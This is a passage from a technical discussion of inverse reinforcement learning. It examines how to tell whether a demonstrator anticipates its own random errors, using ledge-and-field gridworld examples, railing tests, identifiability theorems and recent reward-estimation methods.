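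### Errors of choice

The evidence on movement can't settle whether people anticipate errors of choice, and direct evidence on that is scarce. A person may know that their hand shakes but not expect to choose the wrong road next week. Touching a screen hundreds of times gives quick feedback about how much the touches scatter, whereas bad decisions are rarer and people can explain them away.

Ke's work in economic theory describes agents who anticipate their own mistakes. Such an agent sometimes chooses an inferior option by mistake, expects to do so again, and takes this into account when comparing plans. The self-consistent model rests on the same idea. The theory makes the assumption precise enough to test, but it is not evidence that people behave this way.

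*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) examines how people explain others' choices. 120 participants saw maps of someone walking to a restaurant, after earlier episodes suggested that the walker preferred a vegetarian café. In one map, the walker passes a doughnut shop on the way to the café and ends up in the shop. In the other, the walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café. Participants rated temptation as the best explanation for the first path and avoiding temptation as the best for the second.

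People find it natural that someone would take a detour to guard against their own future choices, which is a reason not to rule out foresight when a demonstrator takes one. It is weaker evidence about what real walkers do, since the participants were judging drawings. Temptation also differs from softmax noise because it pulls predictably in one direction. The naive agent in the same paper's computer model does not foresee that its preferences will change, yet it does average over its own later softmax choices. An analyst may therefore need to decide separately whether a demonstrator foresees its temptations and whether it foresees its random errors.

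Inexperienced demonstrators raise the same problem. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, use the soft-optimal model and treat the temperature, 1/β, as a measure of inexperience. In simulations, inferring expertise and reward together gave errors about a hundred times smaller than inference with wrong assumptions about expertise. They prefer this model to a Boltzmann policy, which they say accounts for only the best way to do a task. That isn't quite right, because a Boltzmann agent, which doesn't anticipate its own noise, also chooses equally good actions equally often.

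Treating temperature as inexperience is also a problem because a higher temperature means a larger entropy bonus, so a beginner would have a stronger preference for keeping options open than an expert with the same goals. If the noise is poor decision-making, the self-consistent model suits a beginner who knows how often they choose badly, and the non-anticipating model suits one who doesn't.

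## Telling the two models apart

Watching a demonstrator in a single environment is usually not enough to tell whether it anticipates its own noise, because the two standard models explain its behaviour equally well if the reward may take any value. Changing the demonstrator's later options can separate the models.

### A perfect fit either way

Any policy that gives every action some probability is the softmax of some Q-function, and under either standard model that Q-function corresponds to some reward. Each model can therefore match whatever action frequencies the analyst observes. Both reach the same maximum likelihood regardless of the number of trips, so more data doesn't help tell them apart.

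An analyst who sees the soft-optimal demonstrator take the field 75% of the time could reasonably reach the wrong explanation. The analyst may correctly conclude that the demonstrator is soft-optimal and that the reward for entering the field is −1, or wrongly conclude that the demonstrator is non-anticipating and that the reward is 1.08. (This second reward is the earlier one, with its bonus of 0.69 per field cell, after potential shaping.) Both explanations assign the same penalty to a fall, so the rewards differ in only one number, and a preference for simple rewards doesn't help the analyst choose. A Bayesian comparison of the models would produce an answer, but it would depend on whether the analyst's prior favours −1 or 1.08 as the reward for entering the field.

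Tasks with a deadline are a partial exception. Cao and colleagues study tasks with a fixed number of steps and a reward that stays the same throughout. The demonstrator's policy may change as the deadline approaches, and a single fixed reward can't always explain all of those policies. A deadline separates the two noise models only if h changes with the time left. In the two-room example, h is always 0.69 in the free room and almost zero in the strict one, so R + h explains the soft-optimal demonstrator at every stage.

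### The railing test

Suppose the analyst has learned a reward from the original ledge and field. Somebody then puts a railing on the ledge, so that both actions there move the agent forward.

| Demonstrator | Takes the ledge before | Takes the ledge after | Wrong model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | 25% | 73% | 25% |
| Non-anticipating | 73% | 73% | 96% |

The soft-optimal demonstrator now has two good actions in every cell of both routes, so the entropy bonuses cancel and only the penalty of 1 for entering the field remains. An analyst who assumed the non-anticipating model has learned a penalty of 0.69 per ledge cell and has no reason to drop it, and so expects the demonstrator to keep avoiding the ledge.

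The railing does not change the non-anticipating demonstrator's choices, because the best route along the ledge is as good as before. An analyst who assumed the soft-optimal model has inferred that the field is worse than the ledge by 3.08 instead of 1, because without the railing the field's extra options offset 2.08 of the difference in that model. With the railing, the ledge offers the same options, so the offset disappears and the model predicts that almost everybody will take the ledge.

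If the analyst knows the first policy exactly, the test needs few observations. With the soft-optimal demonstrator, ten trips past the railing favour the right model by about 150 to 1, averaging the log odds. With the non-anticipating demonstrator, evidence of the same strength takes about 17 trips.

The test assumes that the reward depends on which cell a move leads to. If the penalty for falling were attached to the second action itself, it would still apply after the railing made that action safe.

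### What the new environment should change

The railing also makes the ledge safer, so a demonstrator that doesn't anticipate its own noise but actually dislikes standing beside an open drop would also switch to the ledge once the railing was up. To tell the two models apart, the analyst should therefore change the number of near-equal later choices and keep the reward fixed.

A second railing can distinguish the effect of fear from the effect of lost options. This one blocks the second action, so nobody can fall, but each ledge cell has only one way forward. The next table gives the share of trips along the ledge. Two of its rows include an assumed dislike of 0.69 per ledge cell, and in the first of those two, either railing is assumed to remove the dislike.

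| Demonstrator | No railing | Railing, one way on | Railing, two ways on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | 25% | 25% | 73% |
| Non-anticipating | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Non-anticipating, dislikes an open drop | 25% | 73% | 73% |
| Non-anticipating, dislikes the ledge itself | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Both the demonstrator and the analyst have to treat the two ways of continuing as separate options. If the demonstrator treats them as the same action, it will stay at 25% even if it is soft-optimal.

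A larger version of the same environment may not help the analyst tell the models apart. If both routes grow from three cells to six, the soft-optimal demonstrator takes the field 96% of the time. The non-anticipating model also predicts 96% if the analyst applies the learned penalty of 0.69 to the new ledge cells. The analyst has to change the number of options while keeping the place the same, because otherwise a reward for the place can reproduce the effect of the options.

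A change in the demonstrator's noise between the two environments can also spoil the test, but for only one of the two mismatched fits. Under the non-anticipating fit to the soft-optimal demonstrator, the field is the better route, so the model predicts that at most half the trips will use the ledge at any positive β, and the observed 73% refutes it. Under the soft-optimal fit to the non-anticipating demonstrator, the predicted 96% falls to 73% if β has dropped to about a third of its former value. To rule out such a drop, the analyst can include the same simple choice in both environments, with nothing following it. If β had dropped to a third, the log odds of that choice would have too.

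When the drop is 10, the railing test can't distinguish the non-anticipating demonstrator from the self-consistent one, which knows it almost never falls. Removing an inferior option can distinguish them. Suppose the traveller from the first section can no longer dawdle at the junction and always catches the connection, which is worth 1.

| Traveller | Takes the junction route before | After |
|---|---|---|
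| Soft-optimal | 60% | 52% |
| Non-anticipating | 52% | 52% |
| Self-consistent | 46% | 52% |

The direction of the change identifies the model. But the effect is small, so an analyst would need about 650 trips under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the soft-optimal traveller's response at the 5% significance level. A transport researcher could look for the same pattern when a city closes a minor road, provided the closure leaves congestion unchanged and drivers know about it before they choose their route.

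### Pooling environments

Most theory about several environments aims instead to remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping. Cao and colleagues consider soft-optimal demonstrators with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount rates. The environments must differ enough that no change to the reward, other than adding a constant, counts as shaping in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if some pair of non-trivial potentials, one for each environment, gives the same shaped reward, the observations fit that reward and the original equally well.

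When the condition holds, Cao and colleagues prove that the reward consistent with both policies "either does not exist, or is identified up to addition of a constant". The first possibility makes the soft-optimal model testable, though they focus on the second. With 100 states and four actions, the two policies supply 600 independent numbers, while the reward has 399 unknowns once the constant is set aside. That leaves 201 equations that are guaranteed to hold only if the model is right. With two actions per state, only one equation is left, so the test is much weaker.

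The same calculation works for the non-anticipating model if the analyst replaces log π with log(π / max π). The analyst can therefore run both versions and see which fails.

Both models may fit the behaviour in both environments. If h is the same in both, the reward R + h explains the soft-optimal demonstrator under the non-anticipating model, as it did when the routes grew longer. More generally, the wrong model still fits if shaping terms for the two environments can account for the change in h. Each model may then identify a unique reward, up to a constant, and the two rewards will differ. Identification theorems assume that the behavioural model is correct, so finding a unique reward is not evidence that the model is right.

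In Cao and colleagues' version, the reward depends on the state and the action, so a penalty for stepping off the ledge would remain after someone built a railing. To use their method here, the analyst would have to rewrite it for rewards that depend on where the action leads.

Their condition is also hard to check as stated. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent rank test. For each action, the analyst subtracts each environment's discounted transition matrix from the identity matrix and puts the two results side by side, then stacks these rows for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The analyst can check this before collecting any demonstrations, but meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that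 h will change, so the railing test needs its own prediction from each model.

Rolland and colleagues also show that the reward can't be fully identified, however many demonstrators there are, if part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather or a stock market might. The analyst can't learn how much a demonstrator likes sunshine by watching actions that don't affect the weather. This ambiguity is harmless because no policy can change the amount of sunshine. They then give conditions under which a reward that fits two environments leads to optimal behaviour in a third, even when the reward remains ambiguous.

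With limited data, two environments that differ only slightly are of little use because, as Cao and colleagues point out, the equations may magnify small errors in the estimated policies. Rawat and Rust report that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) likewise found rank conditions insufficient with finite data, and bounded the reward error in terms of the angles between the environments' transition laws. Estimation errors can also make a correct noise model appear to fail, because noisy estimates never satisfy all the spare equations exactly. A misfit is therefore evidence against the model only if it is larger than sampling error would produce.

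### Restricting the reward

Another way to make the models testable is to limit what the reward can depend on. Economists and engineers often write the reward as a weighted sum of a few features. Rolland and colleagues show that the weights are easier to recover when there are fewer features. Limiting the reward in this way may also keep the wrong noise model from fitting perfectly.

Suppose the map has a second ledge and field, each six cells long, with the same penalty for entering the field. The soft-optimal demonstrator takes the shorter field 75% of the time and the longer one 96% of the time. Suppose also that the reward has only two features, falling and entering a field. The soft-optimal model fits both rates with the true weights of −10 and −1. The non-anticipating model needs an entry weight of +1.08 for the shorter field and +3.16 for the longer one. No single weight fits both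 rates, so enough data will rule out this model without any change to the environment.

If the analyst adds a sensible third feature, the number of cells next to a drop, the non-anticipating model fits perfectly again, with a weight of −0.69 on that feature and the true weights on the other two. The analyst would probably report that the demonstrator is afraid of heights. If the demonstrator is non-anticipating and the analyst assumes the soft-optimal model, the same feature gets a weight of +0.69, and the demonstrator appears to prefer cells next to a drop.

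A feature does this whenever it varies with the number of good options. Hazards reduce that number and intersections increase it, and an analyst would naturally include both as features. Rolland and colleagues recommend features partly because they make the reward easier to interpret, but an error in the noise model is also easier to mistake for part of the reward when it appears as a weight labelled "hazard".

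A poor fit of the two-feature reward is also ambiguous, because either the noise model or the missing feature may be the cause. Data from this map can't distinguish the two, but adding a railing to one of the ledges could make that possible.

### Averaging over models

An analyst who can't choose between the models could assign each a probability and average the rewards they imply. For the soft-optimal demonstrator on the original map, the field is worse than the ledge by 1 under the correct, soft-optimal model and better by 1.08 under the wrong model. With equal probabilities, the field is better by 0.04 on average, so an agent that maximises the average reward takes it. If the analyst gives the soft-optimal model more than 52%, the agent takes the ledge instead.

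The decision thus depends on a probability that the data can't change, because both models fit perfectly. Averaging also hides the disagreement, since a difference of 0.04 in the averaged reward looks like near-indifference even though the options differ by about 1 under each model. It is more useful to keep the two rewards separate and compare the decisions they lead to. If the decisions agree, the choice of noise model doesn't matter for this purpose, and if they differ, the analyst knows which comparison to test. Averaging is more defensible after a test like the railing, because the probabilities then reflect evidence about the demonstrator.

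### Learning the model together with the reward

An algorithm might learn how the demonstrator plans while learning the reward, instead of choosing a planning model from a list. The main objection is an impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), which Shah and colleagues restate with a one-line proof. A planner is a rule that turns rewards into policies. For any observed policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy, so it produces the policy from any reward, and even unlimited data can't exclude it.

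According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that degenerate solutions remain even when the algorithm favours planners and rewards that are jointly simple. For example, an agent that minimises −R behaves identically in every environment to one that maximises R, and its description is hardly longer.

The result matters less when the question is which of two named models is right. Neither model ignores or minimises the reward, so the degenerate planners are excluded, and a change in h can distinguish the two models. The result still limits what a successful test establishes. If the soft-optimal model predicts the effect of the railing and the non-anticipating model doesn't, the analyst has ruled out the non-anticipating model but hasn't proved the soft-optimal one.

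To learn a planner from data, Shah and colleagues assume, as the railing test does, that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. The minimiser of −R also satisfies this assumption, so they need a further assumption, and they try two.

One version assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. This excludes the minimiser, but it also biases the choice between the two standard models. If a soft-optimal demonstrator takes the field 75% of the time, it loses 0.75 per trip on average under the correct, soft-optimal model. Under the non-anticipating model, the field is the better route and the demonstrator loses only 0.27, by taking the ledge too often. If the demonstrator is instead non-anticipating, the loss is 0.27 under the correct model and 0.83 under the soft-optimal one. An algorithm that selects the model with the smaller loss therefore chooses the non-anticipating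 model both times. This happens because, in any task, the non-anticipating model makes the demonstrator's most likely action optimal.

Their other version, which assumes that the analyst knows the reward in some tasks, is much more informative here. If an experimenter pays people according to the original ledge-and-field rewards and they care only about the money, the soft-optimal model predicts that 75% will take the field and the non-anticipating model predicts 27%. One environment is then enough to tell the models apart, because the analyst can no longer make both fit by inferring a different reward for each. The analyst must still assume that people plan in the same way when nobody is paying them. That is a substantial assumption, and Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task.

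### Recent methods under the soft-optimal assumption

Methods from 2025 and 2026 have improved reward estimation from large data sets, but most assume soft optimality without testing it. Van der Laan and colleagues let the reward and the transition probabilities take almost any form while keeping the softmax structure. They use the log of the observed policy as a stand-in for the reward and derive confidence intervals for quantities such as the difference in value between two policies. Because the log policy always fits, demonstrations from one environment can't provide evidence against soft optimality.

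Their confidence intervals account for sampling error, assuming the model is correct. If the demonstrator in the ledge-and-field world is non-anticipating, the method estimates that always taking the field is worse than always taking the ledge by 3.08, when the true difference is 1. More data narrows the interval around 3.08. They also estimate the value an agent would get if it re-planned with fewer actions available. The two noise models are especially likely to disagree about this value, because only the soft-optimal model gives extra value to duplicate actions.

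Rawat and Rust describe two other recent methods that share the assumption. Kang and colleagues (2025) train one neural network for the soft Q-values and another for the expected value of the next state, without needing a model of the transitions. Lee and colleagues (2026) estimate what readers of serialised fiction want, using the text of the chapters as part of the state. To choose among the rewards that fit the data, both methods fix the reward of one action in each state, as economists usually do. Lee and colleagues set the reward for leaving the story to zero. Either noise model can still fit perfectly with these rewards fixed, so the assumption doesn't help tell the two models apart.

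Predictions about new conditions provide a test. According to Rawat and Rust, Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee and colleagues each fitted a model to a control group and accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour would change in a field experiment. An accurate prediction of this kind is better evidence than a good fit to the original data, because the model could have failed. It supports the reward, the beliefs and the noise model together. It supports soft optimality in particular only if the treatment changed how many good options people had later, and if a non-anticipating model fitted to the same control group would have predicted something different.

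Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, doesn't avoid the problem either. It learns a separate shaping term so that the remaining reward will work in new environments. Rawat and Rust note that its guarantee requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. With a non-anticipating demonstrator, R − h also depends only on the state, so the method would keep h in the reward meant for new environments.

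### When the error cancels

The difference between the two models doesn't matter if the analyst only wants to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the original environment. Skalse and Abate's condition for a fit, f(R̂) = g(R), implies that planning with the assumed model returns the demonstrator's own policy. The inferred reward is still wrong, but planning with the same model used to fit it cancels the error's effect on the policy.

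If the reward is flexible and the roads stay the same, either model can be used to forecast how many drivers will use each road next Tuesday. The choice of model matters when predicting traffic after a new bridge opens, because the bridge changes the drivers' later options. If the reward is limited to a few features, even next Tuesday's forecast may be wrong, because the fit isn't exact.

The cancellation also requires fitting and planning to use the same β and discount rate. An engineer might raise β for planning so that the robot copies a person's intentions with fewer apparent mistakes. Suppose the person is soft-optimal and the engineer fits at β = 1 but plans at β = 5. With the correct model, the robot takes the ledge, the better route, 95% of the time. With the non-anticipating model in both steps, it takes the field 99.5% of the time, although the two versions behave identically when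 planning also uses β = 1.
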